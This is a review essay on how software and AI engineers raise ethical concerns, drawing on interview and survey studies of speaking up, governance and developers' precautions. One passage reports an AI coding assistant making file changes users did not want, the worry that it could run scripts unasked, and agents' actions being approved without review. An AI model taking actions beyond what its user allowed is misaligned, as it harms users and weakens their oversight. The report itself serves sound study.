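Engineers often began by proposing a technical fix. One man's boss wanted an app to show where workers were at all times, although most had installed it on their personal phones. The engineer suggested switching off the tracking whenever someone left the work site. His boss agreed that the company could not monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the change because it was too much work. The boss already understood the problem, so a better explanation of the ethics would probably not have helped.

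Other people negotiated by appealing to what the organisation already wanted. A machine learning researcher worried that others could use his project, which identified people from their faces, for surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too short of staff to build it and proposed facial verification instead, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. They agreed, but this argument holds only while the team is short of staff, so the company may return to the original plan if it hires more engineers.

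Some engineers refused to do the work, not always openly. One person who was asked to get around spam filters deliberately built a poor version, and another only pretended to finish a task. Both handled their concerns informally, in ways a manager might mistake for incompetence. A few asked to move to another project, which was easier for senior staff and at organisations with plenty of other work. One respondent's company had a policy that anyone could decline projects involving military use. Such a policy spares employees from having to persuade their boss, but it does not stop the project.

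Open refusal could work when the engineer had enough leverage. A man working on hospital software thought a rushed update would put patients at risk, so he refused to do it and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

Engineers typically resigned only as a last resort, after managers had rejected a fix or a compromise. Resigning got them away from the work, but the company could often hire a replacement and carry on. One contractor who walked away regretted not having taken the job and done it badly. Other departures did matter. One person heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left, and another thought his team could not deploy its model without him. Many engineers avoided the problem earlier by turning down job offers or not applying, though one admitted that "the big bag of money" made this difficult. Very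 few considered going to the authorities. One man gathered documents about a project, intending to take them to the FBI, but did not go through with it.

### What made people feel able to act

Money came up repeatedly. Engineers found it easier to object if they had savings, little debt or nobody to support. One had received a life insurance payment after his father died and no longer needed the salary. The consultant on the flood insurance project had parents who promised to help if he could not pay his rent. People with families to support, or with medical conditions, could more easily convince themselves that they had no choice.

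Many foreign engineers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which depend on their employment. One interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on these visas often have to find another job very quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever is available. He said he would only leave a job if he already had another.

Employers can also threaten a person's career without dismissing them. An engineer at a humanitarian organisation worried that its job-matching app did not vet employers properly. He quoted the organisation's code of ethics to senior management and asked them to investigate or slow the project down. Citing the code did not protect him. The director told him that his contract prevented his dismissal, but that the aid sector was small and his career in it was "pretty much over".

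Some engineers also felt like outcasts because nobody else at work shared their concern. One used the company directory to find people who cared about the same issues, started reading and discussion groups with them, and felt "much more grounded" as a result. Several described anxiety or depression, and the consultant who quit the insurance project said he had once been so distressed by what he was asked to do that he vomited in the car park before work. Support from colleagues can make this easier to bear, and it can also provide leverage. One interviewee thought managers might ignore a single objector but could not risk losing "a big chunk of employees". Yet hardly anyone mentioned unions, and one man who had tried to organise one had done so alone.

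Trust and access to executives encouraged some people to speak up, as the research on psychological safety would predict, and hostile managers discouraged others. But some respondents found it harder to challenge a boss they liked. One interviewee said that working remotely had weakened his ties to his manager, so he cared less about the manager's opinion and found it easier to raise his concern.

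### Power or awareness

Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers mainly lack the power to get problems fixed. Companies and universities have put much of their effort into helping people notice ethical problems, through training, checklists and software for testing whether a model is fair. The engineers in the study had noticed problems without any of these, but many could not get them fixed. A fix takes time and money, which managers control. If an engineer objects to a whole business, there may be no fix that the company would accept, so the engineer's only leverage is to stop working. Software engineers are relatively well paid and in demand, so workers with fewer options presumably have even less power. The researchers want employees to build collective power and courses to teach students how to argue for a concern as well as how to recognise one.

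Widder and colleagues' recruitment method limits this argument. They advertised for people with ethical concerns, some of them in channels devoted to ethics, so almost everyone who replied was already aware of a problem. An engineer who had built a harmful system without noticing would have had nothing to report. The study therefore cannot show whether more harm results from lack of awareness or from lack of power. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection rules out general claims, such as claims about how common a given concern is.

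Many engineers may also see nothing wrong with work that troubled these respondents. Military use was the most common concern in Widder's survey, but in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students in Canada and the United States, 48% had no concern about their labour being used for military purposes. Some of these students may have thought carefully about military work and decided that it is justified. Giving more power to people who have no concern would not lead them to object.

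Self-selection probably makes the outcomes look worse, too. Someone who lost a job over a concern has more reason to answer a survey about it than someone whose manager quickly fixed the problem. This may partly explain why Widder's respondents sound so much more frustrated than Doteveryone's, 79% of whom were satisfied after reporting a concern. The engineers were also explaining their own behaviour after the event, and may have found it more comfortable to say they had no power than to admit they had not tried very hard.

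The argument is stronger about what happens after someone notices a problem. The manager who agreed about the tracking app but would not pay for the fix is good evidence for this, as is the consultant who succeeded with the cranes but failed with the flood insurance. Self-selection may make such cases look more common than they are, but it does not explain why the outcomes differed.

Doteveryone's broader sample also suggests that commercial pressure is a bigger obstacle than indifference, though indifference is not negligible. Overall, 15% of respondents named revenue and growth as the greatest barrier to considering consequences, while 8% named a lack of interest. Among respondents in AI, the figures were 23% and 15%.

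The figures on leaving are more ambiguous. Among people who had seen a harmful decision, 26% of senior managers left, compared with 18% overall. If people resigned mainly because they lacked power inside the company, senior managers should have been less likely to leave. But they can better afford to leave, and Widder's interviews suggest that this matters a great deal. Someone who resigns may have had too little power to change a decision, but they had enough money or job offers to leave. The people with the least power may stay and say nothing, and a survey that counts resignations will not include them in that count.

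## A 2025 survey of who raises ethical issues with senior colleagues

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) asked 217 software practitioners about ethical issues in their employers' products, and how often they shared their views on these issues with more senior colleagues. The survey covered software in general. Developers made up 37% of respondents, data scientists 14% and testers 12%, so AI practitioners were probably a minority.

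### Two rounds of recruitment

Olson and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. In August 2024 they accepted 150 people, requiring only software experience. In January 2025 they accepted 68 more, this time having sought women, people of colour and people from the Global South. They rejected 38 people, including one who finished the survey in 19 seconds, for failing simple checks such as picking out the programming language from a list that also included Docker and Scrum.

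The second round gave the survey an unusual sample. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that most drew on the United States, the United Kingdom or Europe, and that only 43% reported participants' gender and race. In Olson's survey, by contrast, a third of respondents lived in Africa. But the survey's demographic results are hard to interpret because over half of the respondents were either white men from the Global North (62) or Black women from the Global South (61).

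### The questions that only 123 people saw

The survey defined an ethical concern as any practice, decision or feature that could harm users or society. It offered 16 categories, from privacy and discrimination to addiction and scams. Earlier researchers had drawn up these categories partly from complaints in app reviews. Under this broad definition, 123 of the 217 respondents (57%) said their employer's software had ethical issues to some extent, 88 said it had none, and six did not know.

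Respondents mentioned privacy issues most often. Eight said their companies encouraged teams to gather more data than they disclosed to users. Others described software that nobody had properly tested with screen readers, and a feature that let administrators see clients' passwords.

Only the 123 people who had reported an issue saw the main questions about speaking up. A few skipped some questions, so the number of people each percentage is calculated from varies slightly.

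| Question | Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Do you feel your opinions on ethical issues have been valued? | Yes | 75 of 123 (61%) |
| Were you able to intervene when you noticed an issue? | Rarely or never | 30 of 121 (25%) |
| Did you give your perspective to higher-level co-workers? | Rarely or never | 23 of 122 (19%) |
| Did sharing it influence the final product? | Rarely or never | 31 of 116 (27%) |

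These percentages cover only respondents who reported an ethical issue, not all 217 respondents or software practitioners in general. The 94 people who reported none never saw the questions about speaking up. Some of them may work on harmless software, but others may not have noticed a problem or may not have wanted to admit to one. The survey asked about each respondent's employer by name, and Olson and colleagues thought many respondents had probably signed non-disclosure agreements. Anyone too nervous to report an issue in an anonymous survey is probably among the least likely to raise one at work, so the 19% may understate how many people keep quiet.

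The questions about being valued and having influence measure whether speaking up seems worthwhile, but none of the four measures whether it feels safe. On a further question, which nearly everyone answered, 178 of 216 people (82%) said they were comfortable sharing information about the ethical issues they had noticed. Describing a privacy problem in an anonymous questionnaire is much easier than raising it with the manager who caused it, and Olson and colleagues interpret these answers as comfort with sharing information in the survey.

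People who gave their views more often also tended to say that those views influenced the product more often. The rank correlation was a fairly strong 0.585. Olson and colleagues suggest that people may speak up less after others disregard their concerns, much like the nurses who stopped suggesting changes because nobody listened. That is plausible, but people whom managers already trust might both speak up more and have more influence. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

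Commercial pressure also seems to affect how teams treat ethical issues. Of the 22 respondents who said their employer put release deadlines first when developing new features, 14 said this interfered with how teams considered ethical issues. So did 14 of the 25 who said their employer put satisfying investors first. The 103 of 180 respondents who said their employer put quality first reported less interference.

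### Sharing a view and filing a report

The survey question was "Did you give your perspective(s) to higher-level co-workers on ethical issues" in the employer's software. This measures whether people shared a view with someone senior, not whether they made a formal report. Escalation requires a recognised route and a duty to respond, which the question doesn't cover.

A tester could truthfully say that she had given her perspective if she had logged a privacy incident that the company had to answer, or if she had only mentioned the problem to a senior developer over lunch. A colleague who told the boss that there was no problem could say the same, because a perspective does not have to be an objection.

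The question could also miss some formal reports. Someone who avoided their managers and used an ethics hotline might answer "never" despite having escalated the concern. The survey therefore doesn't give an estimate of the escalation rate or a reliable upper limit on it.

At most 81% of those who answered shared their views more than rarely. In Doteveryone's British survey, 47% of people who had seen a harmful decision raised it with a manager or human resources. The two figures are hard to compare because Doteveryone asked what people had done about decisions that troubled them, whereas Olson and colleagues asked about giving opinions in general. An engineer might talk to her boss about privacy every week and still not mention the one decision that worries her.

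### Why women seemed to speak up more

Women shared their views with senior colleagues more often than men did, and were more likely to feel that those views were valued. Olson and colleagues ranked everyone's answers and tested whether women's ranks differed from men's by more than chance would explain. For sharing views, a gap this large would appear less than once in 1,000 times if there were no real difference. The effect size is about 0.28 (the test statistic, 3.08, divided by the square root of the number of respondents), which is close to moderate by convention.

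The patterns were similar for race and region. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to feel valued, and Black and South Asian respondents more often said their views had influenced the product. Nationality and place of residence were associated with answers to all four questions in the table. Olson and colleagues do not state how many comparisons they made, but testing at least ten demographic characteristics against thirteen questions would require 130 or more, so some of the weaker results are probably due to chance.

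The gender result is too strong to dismiss as chance, but gender may not explain it. Of the 90 women in the full sample, 66 (73%) lived in the Global South, compared with 12 of the 94 men (13%). Sixty-nine of the women were Black, and 63 of the men were white. Comparing women with men in this sample therefore largely means comparing Black women in Africa with white men in Europe and North America.

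Olson and colleagues tried to separate gender from region by dividing people into four groups. For sharing views, the only significant difference was between men from the Global North and women from the Global South. With so few men from the South and women from the North, they could easily have missed a difference between men and women within the same region. The results on influence point more clearly to region. Both women and men living in the Global South reported more influence over the final product than women in the North.

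To explain this, Olson and colleagues point to the 72 South African practitioners in the sample. They suggest that Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy that emphasises communal responsibility, encourages employers to listen to dissent, and that South African corporate governance gives more weight to employees than the American model does. The survey measured neither. People in different countries may also use answer scales differently. In addition, many of the women from the South probably joined in the second round, when respondents typically took almost twice as long to complete the survey.

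Another possibility is that the women worked for employers that paid more attention to ethical issues. The women reported more discussion of these issues when they started their jobs, and said their employers more often considered how new features would affect different groups of users. If that explains the difference, men in the same workplaces might have spoken up just as much.

*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI researchers and engineers, found a different pattern. Women gave less favourable answers than men across questions on matters such as belonging, pay and how employers handle misconduct. Respondents rated statements including "My perspective is valued, even if it is different from others." The survey received 796 complete responses between November 2023 and March 2024, about 70% of them from people with employers in North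 America or Europe.

That survey asked about working life in general, not specifically about product concerns. Its organisers advertised it heavily through groups for under-represented people in AI, whose members may have been more likely to reply if they had a complaint. Women made up 61% of respondents but about 22% of the AI workforce. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that women in Western AI companies find it easier than men to speak up.

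### How role and region relate to knowledge and practice

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, recruiting 276 through Prolific and 138 through online forums. Their invitations did not mention ethics, which should have reduced the self-selection that affected Widder's study. The survey was intended for people in AI development roles, but 107 respondents had no professional experience of developing AI or had a role that did not fit its categories. Most of the results below come from the other 307.

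Respondents rated their familiarity with nine ethical principles, such as privacy and accountability, and with eight governance initiatives, such as the European Union's AI Act. They reported being more familiar with the principles, which averaged about 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, than with the governance initiatives, which averaged about 2.9. Nobody tested their actual knowledge, such as whether they could say what the AI Act requires.

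Managers felt most familiar with the governance initiatives, while testers and security staff felt least familiar. This could matter for escalation, because a tester may find a fault without realising that an outside standard covers it, and a manager who knows the standard may never hear about the fault.

Role accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in how familiar people felt with the principles, but 15.5% of the variation in how often they considered ethical principles at work. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that the norms of a role or organisation influence what people do more than they influence what people know.

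The differences between particular roles are less reliable. About 92% of both testers and security staff considered ethical principles at least occasionally, compared with 85% of developers and 75% of requirements analysts, who specify what a system should do. But the survey included only 20 testers and 13 security specialists with AI experience. Judging by the percentages, about a dozen of each seem to have answered this question, so one different answer would have changed either group's figure by about eight percentage points.

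Region was more clearly related to knowledge of governance initiatives than to knowledge of principles. North Americans reported the most familiarity with every initiative except the EU's AI Act, where Europeans did. But Europeans rated themselves least familiar, on average, with most of the ethical principles. This is surprising, because Deng and colleagues found consistently higher awareness of responsible AI in studies of European practitioners, who often credited EU privacy law. People who deal with detailed rules may judge their own knowledge more strictly, or the two groups of Europeans may have differed.

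North American managers were the most likely to say their company had an ethics committee (57%), while European managers were the most likely to say it had ethics guidelines (64%). Among managers elsewhere, 87% said their company regularly audited its AI systems for compliance with ethical standards, but that appears to be 13 of 15 people.

Women in Baldwin's survey felt more familiar with the ethical principles than men did, and considered them more often. This supports the idea that women pay more attention to ethical issues, in a sample where only about one person in ten lived in Africa. However, Baldwin and colleagues also used an analysis that selected the most useful of about 150 possible predictors of how often people considered ethics. It kept familiarity with the principles, a positive view of regulation, and familiarity with an American executive order on AI, but not gender or role.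 Gender and role may still matter, because such methods often drop one of two overlapping predictors, but they added little to the prediction once the analysis included what people knew and thought about the rules.

Baldwin and colleagues conclude that knowledge of governance initiatives "drives ethical practice". Their data show only a correlation, and people who already care about ethics probably read more about regulation. Training staff on the AI Act might therefore change their behaviour less than the correlation suggests.

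The survey also asked how often people considered ethical principles, not what they did when they found a problem. A developer who noticed biased training data could answer "always" whether they quietly corrected it, escalated the problem, or worried about it and told nobody.

Some of those who wanted to report a problem might not have known whom to tell. Baldwin and colleagues asked managers who was responsible for ensuring that people followed ethical principles. Managers could choose more than one answer, and 64% named the development team, 64% upper management, 43% an ethics committee, and 43% the legal and compliance team. A developer at a company that relies on the development team may have nobody to escalate to except the colleagues who built the system.

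Even people who know a rule may not take it seriously. One AI researcher, asked about the ethics statements that accompany research papers, reported always writing that the work posed no risk: "Honestly I lie and alway repeat the same 2 sentences".

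## How AI developers handle risks they notice early

A risk is usually easiest to deal with before a team has chosen a model or announced a launch date. A developer who finds customers' phone numbers in a training dataset in the first week can pick another dataset. If the developer finds them after release, the team may have to retrain the model and tell the customers.

No published survey appears to have asked AI practitioners what they did about early signs of risk and related their answers to both formal governance and the conditions for speaking up. *Safety First* (2026) measures psychological safety with a scale based on Edmondson's work, but relates it to whether employees use AI tools. One of the scale's 11 statements is that team members "raise concerns they have about team plans or decisions", so using the scale to predict escalation would be partly circular.

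Two newer projects are closer to the subject, though neither appears to have published results. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has designed a survey of AI company insiders that covers disclosure channels and barriers to speaking up. In *Prestige Tax*, James-Hartree (2026) invited junior researchers at AI safety organisations to answer a four-minute survey about rank and silence. On its own, a sample of junior staff could not show whether senior staff speak up more.

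The most detailed evidence on early risks comes from two studies, one of developers who build on existing AI models and one of developers who write code with AI assistants. Both recorded what people did when they worried about a fault, but neither measured escalation.

### Developers who build on other people's models

Developers increasingly build products by adapting pre-trained models, which other organisations have trained for general tasks. They often cannot fully inspect these models, but they inherit any faults in them. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied how these developers deal with possible failures.

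Gao and colleagues emailed 667 users of Hugging Face, the largest public library of pre-trained models, and 13 gave interviews of about an hour. Five more interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. Two interviews produced nothing useful, which left 16. The researchers then used Prolific to survey 86 people, after rejecting another 44 who lacked experience, described implausible projects or failed attention checks. Only two of the interviewees and about one in ten survey respondents worked on systems whose failure could kill someone or cause serious damage.

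The interviewers asked about "AI safety" in general, and people mostly mentioned practical faults such as invented facts, privacy leaks and offensive answers. When someone brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence, the interviewer steered the conversation back. The study therefore covers faults a developer might be able to fix. It provides little evidence about objections to a whole product or business, which the engineers Widder studied found hardest to resolve.

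### What they worried about

Gao and colleagues checked whether developers worried about the right things, using 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near-harm. They sorted the cases into the categories from the interviews, and one incident could belong to several categories. In the table, "fine-tuning" means further training that adapts a model to a particular product.

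| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Survey respondents who rated it very or extremely important | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 78% | 32.4% |
| Unreliable behaviour | 8 | 87% | 50.3% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 87% | 2.1% |
| Problems in the fine-tuning data | 7 | 97% | 7.6% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 81% | 30.9% |
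| Problems in the pre-training data | 5 | 96% | 0.5% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 87% | 27.7% |
| Unsafe storage or transfer of data and models | 4 | 84% | 3.1% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that awareness is generally high. For every survey item, such as private data or biased output, at least 78% of respondents said the issue matters. Agreeing with a survey item is easy, however, and the interviews are a better guide to what developers were thinking about because interviewees had to come up with the concerns themselves. Only about a third of them brought up either kind of misuse, although each kind appeared in more than a quarter of the incidents. In one typical case, an employer let software dismiss staff with no human checking its decisions.

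Gao and colleagues think developers pay too little attention to misuse. They may be right, but the database mostly contains failures that outsiders could see. Few outsiders would learn that a company had stored its data carelessly, so the database will include few such cases. It also leaves out faults that developers catch early, because these never become incidents. And the interviewees may not have built any of the systems in it.

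### What they did about it

Survey respondents rated how highly they prioritised eight actions, from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"). They gave separate ratings for problems with data, model behaviour and misuse. The averages below combine all three.

| Action | Interviewees who mentioned it (of 16) | Average survey score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model for failures | 14 | 3.07 |
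| Repeatedly refine the model or system | 11 | 3.04 |
| Build a dataset for testing failures | 10 | 3.01 |
| Keep clear documentation | 10 | 2.93 |
| Ensure the quality of the data | 9 | 3.25 |
| Follow security practices | 9 | 3.24 |
| Work with other teams and experts | 9 | 3.09 |
| Collect users' feedback about failures | 9 | 2.86 |
| Filter the model's inputs and outputs | 7 | Not asked |
| Monitor inputs and outputs after release | 7 | Not asked |
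| Study information about the model | 5 | Not asked |
| Examine what the datasets contain | 3 | Not asked |
| Work out what is sensitive for the product's users | 3 | Not asked |

An average of about 3 means that people typically treated an action as a regular part of their work. It does not measure how well they did it, so three interviewees who used different methods could all give themselves the same score. One tested a language model by picking some questions at random and checking whether the answers seemed safe. Another scored the outputs automatically and then had people review the worst ones. A third, who was building speech recognition for children in rural areas, worked with local organisations to record more accents and retrained the model on them.

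Developers did more about bad model behaviour than about misuse, both in testing for it (3.22 versus 2.94) and in refining their systems in response (3.24 versus 2.98). This makes sense, because retraining a model will not stop an employer from using it to choose whom to dismiss. Someone would have to restrict who can buy the product or what the contract allows, and developers rarely have that authority. Escalation should therefore matter most for misuse, but the published survey results don't show whether people told anyone who could impose such restrictions.

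The item on working with other teams comes closest to measuring escalation. One interviewee, who was not a privacy expert, took questions about customer data to the legal or compliance team and said, "if they say no, I just stop". This counts as escalation if the company expects those teams to answer. But the item also covered collecting data with another organisation and asking a specialist to help design a test, so its score of 3.09 does not measure how often people escalated a concern.

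Developers document their work for different reasons. One interviewee recorded the choice of model, the test results and the attempts to reduce risk so that the company could audit them. Another used disclaimers to avoid responsibility for failures. Between 24% and 34% of survey respondents gave documentation a low priority, depending on the type of problem. Collecting users' feedback was the lowest priority of all, partly because developers often saw it as somebody else's job.

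### How weak was early action?

Gao and colleagues mainly criticize developers for doing too little at the start, when they were preparing a project and choosing a model. They base this on the last three rows of the table, where only five of the 16 interviewees mentioned studying information about the model, three mentioned examining datasets, and three mentioned working out what would be sensitive for users. Some interviewees may have given more than one of these answers, so between five and 11 people mentioned any of this early work.

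To keep the survey short, Gao and colleagues asked only about actions that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded all three early actions. The finding that awareness was high but early action was weak therefore depends on what 16 people chose to mention in an hour-long interview. Someone who always reads a model's documentation might not think it worth mentioning. Still, the interviewers asked specifically about concerns and precautions when choosing a model, so the shortage of answers is some evidence that people took few precautions.

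Eight of the 16 developers trusted the companies behind their models, data or tools to have dealt with the risks. One observed that many people choose Meta's models and said, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". If the supplier expects its customers to do the testing, the risks can go untested. The developer will not report the concern to the supplier either, because they assume the supplier has already handled it.

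Developers also had trouble getting the information they needed for early checks. Poor documentation of models and datasets tied with a lack of staff as the highest-rated obstacle, at 4.26 out of 5. For example, a developer cannot judge whether a model suits a medical product if its maker has not published relevant tests. Missing information, rather than a lack of concern, may therefore explain some of the weakness at the start.

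The survey is less useful for ranking these obstacles. Most respondents agreed with almost every statement, from 64% who saw a trade-off between performance and preventing failures to 87% who had trouble understanding how models work. When every statement describes a difficulty, people who tend to agree with survey statements will make all the difficulties look common.

### Precautions that developers invented for themselves

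Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software developers about security and then watched 14 of them write code with an AI assistant. Observation can show what a developer does in the moment, which surveys of general practices cannot. Only three participants were machine learning engineers. Most of the others may only have used AI tools, so they may not count as AI practitioners, but their habits show in detail how people handle a technical risk informally.

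Many of the developers distrusted the assistant, and several had worked out their own ways to control it. One had removed its permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he did not want. Another insisted on reviewing each change separately. He was alarmed to realise during the session that the assistant could run scripts on his computer, and said he would stop it immediately if it ran one without being asked. Others wrote standard instructions describing how their application worked, or created a file of rules for the assistant before starting a task. One developer made it a rule never to show the assistant client details or security keys.

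Bappy and colleagues report that the developers came up with these precautions without formal guidance from their employers. Like the nurses' workarounds, the precautions helped only the person who used them. A colleague using the assistant's default settings could still find unwanted changes in their files.

### When the precautions worked

In the coding sessions, each developer chose a realistic task with no stated security requirements. Most of the paper reports that none of the 14 mentioned security in their first instruction to the assistant, but one passage gives the number as 12. Many had just spent half an hour discussing security with the researchers, and some had named the types of fault they then failed to ask about.

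Two developers caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One was building a feature that let users update their profiles. The assistant's code identified each user by an ID number in the incoming message, without checking that the number matched the logged-in account. Anyone could enter another person's number and rewrite that person's profile. She spotted this immediately, although she had at most two years' professional experience. Five other developers attempted the same task, and none caught a security problem it had not mentioned.

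The other success came from a follow-up question. After fixing a program that sometimes put people's uploaded files in the wrong folders, a developer asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. It pointed out that attackers could overwhelm the service with traffic, which he admitted he had not thought of.

The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. They included the developers who had restricted permissions, insisted on reviewing each change, written standard instructions or created a file of rules. Bappy and colleagues say the precautions developers invented were effective where applied, but the sessions clearly support this only for the follow-up question. Removing permission to write files can prevent unwanted changes, but it cannot reveal that a program fails to check who is logged in. The file of rules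 covered coding style and error handling, so it would not have revealed that flaw either.

A developer could therefore take sensible precautions against one risk and feel safer about another that those precautions don't cover. That false sense of safety is harder to correct when people work out their precautions alone. A security team that saw the file of rules could have suggested a rule about checking users' identities.

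The sessions probably exaggerate how careless the developers would be at work. Nobody was going to use the code, and one man who accepted his result said he would not have been satisfied with it in his job. The assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and newer models may add more protection unprompted. Two successes are also too few to show which developers are likely to catch a flaw. Bappy and colleagues found no clear link with experience, but all their participants had one to five years of it.

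### Awareness did not guarantee care

A larger survey also found a gap between knowing about risks and guarding against them. AI coding agents can ask permission before they take an action, such as running a command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed around 200 developers about how carefully they considered these requests. Of the 147 who knew of at least one incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none.

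Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Developers who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and get tired of approving requests. But the result counts against the idea that developers would take more care if they knew the risks. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

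Some respondents may have expected to catch problems later. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reading code afterwards is a reasonable safeguard against bad code, but it cannot undo the leak if the agent has already sent a password to an outside service.

### Why a concern may never reach a formal channel

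In Gao's survey, practitioners who keep a problem to themselves for different reasons could all describe data quality as a critical task and score 4 out of 4. For example, three people at different companies might each find real customers' phone numbers in a dataset, delete them and tell nobody. The first might work at a company where no one is responsible for data problems. The second might have reported something similar last year and never got a reply. The third might think that cleaning data is part of the job and that there is nothing to report.

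Ana, Ben and Carla need different remedies. Ana's company has to put someone in charge and tell staff who it is. Ben's company has to start answering reports. Carla needs examples of problems that staff should report even after fixing them, because other teams may be using the same data and the customers may have a right to know. A new hotline would help Ana, but Ben would expect no answer and Carla would see no reason to call.

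There is some evidence that Ana's situation is common. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 people in such jobs. Its *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports uncertainty about how organisations would respond to AI security incidents and who would be accountable for harm. ISACA's commentary on the results, *The AI Security Gap*, warns that an acceptable-use policy is not enough without clear owners and defined escalation paths. If auditors and security staff are unsure who would respond, developers in the same organisations probably are too, but the poll did not ask developers whether this uncertainty had ever stopped them from reporting something.

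Gao and colleagues found that 79% of respondents saw unclear or missing risk policies as a challenge. This is limited evidence that they lacked channels for raising concerns, because a developer can have a vague policy and still know whom to ask. One interviewee's company banned any "untrusted third-party library" without making clear what that meant, so staff sometimes had to decide for themselves. They may have had nobody to ask or found it quicker not to. Another interviewee's team had only a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office, but the team was small, so everyone may have known whom to tell about a breach.

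Neither Gao's study nor Bappy's offers much evidence about cases like Ben's. One of Bappy's interviewees complained that executives were pushing AI tools "without understanding the problems and vulnerabilities". He may see little point in warning them, or he may have warned them already. The published interview guide has no question about telling a manager or a security team. Olson's survey, which found a link between speaking up and having influence, is more informative here.

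The evidence is strongest for people like Carla, who do not think they have anything to report. Unlike her, most of the developers in Bappy's coding sessions overlooked the flaws or never looked for them. Others notice a risk but do not treat it as a matter for anyone else. One of Bappy's interviewees said, "That's what code review is for", and another was unsure who was responsible for code that an AI had written. This can also happen in companies with extensive governance. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), practitioners whose projects did not directly involve gender or race overlooked other risks, such as privacy violations.

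In the coding sessions, the researchers could inspect the code themselves, so they could distinguish developers who missed a flaw from those who saw it. Most of the developers had not identified a flaw to report, so there is no need to ask whether they lacked a channel or expected to be ignored. Two did find problems, but they were working alone on an exercise and could fix the code themselves, so the sessions cannot show what they would have done at work.

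Gao's survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it recorded which actions people took and which statements about obstacles they agreed with, but not why a particular concern went no further. It also had no question about fear of retaliation, which could have kept all three hypothetical developers quiet.

A better survey would ask people to recall one specific risk, then ask whether they thought anyone else needed to know, whether they knew whom to tell, and whether they expected that person to act. The answers would still need careful interpretation, because one reason for not reporting a risk can lead to another. For example, a developer may regard leaked phone numbers as routine because her company has never made anyone responsible for receiving such reports. Comparing developers who have the same reporting channel would help separate these reasons.

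*The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 developers at IBM about their awareness of risks in products that use AI agents, their motivation to address those risks and their ability to do so. To study ability, the interviewers asked each developer to describe a risk their team had already tried to reduce, so those answers would not include risks that someone noticed and then dropped.

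## When formal AI governance exists but concerns do not reach it

The technology organisation studied in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* had a governance team, written procedures and training for responsible AI (RAI), the usual corporate name for work on preventing harm from AI systems. In 2023, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University spent about 22 hours observing how staff used these resources. Many of the data scientists saw little connection between responsible AI and their own work.

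### A governance team that staff ignored

Between April and November, the researchers sat in on three meetings of the governance team, eight project meetings, and four sessions in which a member of the governance team worked with a data scientist. They also interviewed two members of that team and three data scientists, and talked informally with two developers. They did not have permission to record, so they relied on notes.

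The governance team had produced templates, step-by-step workflows and training modules. Its members coached people, answered questions and checked on progress. The organisation had also brought in the researchers, who dropped their plan to improve the templates and checklists when they saw that staff hardly used the existing ones.

One data scientist completed only the data sources section of a system design template, which she needed for her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the risk assessment template only if it became compulsory. Another team filled in its templates retrospectively, solely to show clients that it had complied. In the project meetings that included the governance team, responsible AI came up once, in passing. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the immediate answer was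 "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

The data scientist's quick denial of any risk is hard to interpret. It may have been sincere, in which case there was no concern to escalate, or the data scientist may have had a worry and expected that mentioning it would mean more forms before a client's deadline. The researchers saw only meetings and working sessions, so they could also have missed worries that these practitioners discussed among themselves.

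The organisation's governance may have been weaker than it sounds. The developer's remark suggests that staff were free to ignore the risk assessment, and the researchers do not describe any mandatory review that could stop a project. The case is therefore good evidence that coaching and well-designed templates can fail when their use is largely voluntary. It is weaker evidence about compulsory reviews, although data scientists did only the minimum even when their managers asked them directly. The case also covers only one organisation, and the researchers had heard similar accounts only informally, from colleagues elsewhere.

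### Stories of harm from people's own systems

The researchers suspected that news coverage was part of the problem. Staff had read so much about biased hiring and policing systems that they associated responsible AI with race and gender, and assumed that a project involving neither was exempt. The researchers call this a conjecture, but it gave them the idea of intervening by showing practitioners surprising stories about harm from the systems they were building.

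In one of their examples, David is the only employee who uses his building's accessible lift. An AI system that schedules maintenance learns to keep delaying the lift's repairs because it gets little use, and the lift eventually breaks down and traps him for hours.

The researchers built a tool on the language model GPT-4o to produce such stories. From a description of the practitioner's system, it lists people the system might affect, including unlikely ones. It then drafts a story for each combination of person and type of harm, rewrites the predictable ones, picks out the most unusual, adds concrete detail, and selects the two most severe.

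The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners recruited through LinkedIn, Twitter and a chat group for data scientists. Their advertisements mentioned evaluating machine learning models in general, because an invitation to discuss responsible AI would have attracted people who already cared about it. Even so, they classed five of the 29 as existing advocates.

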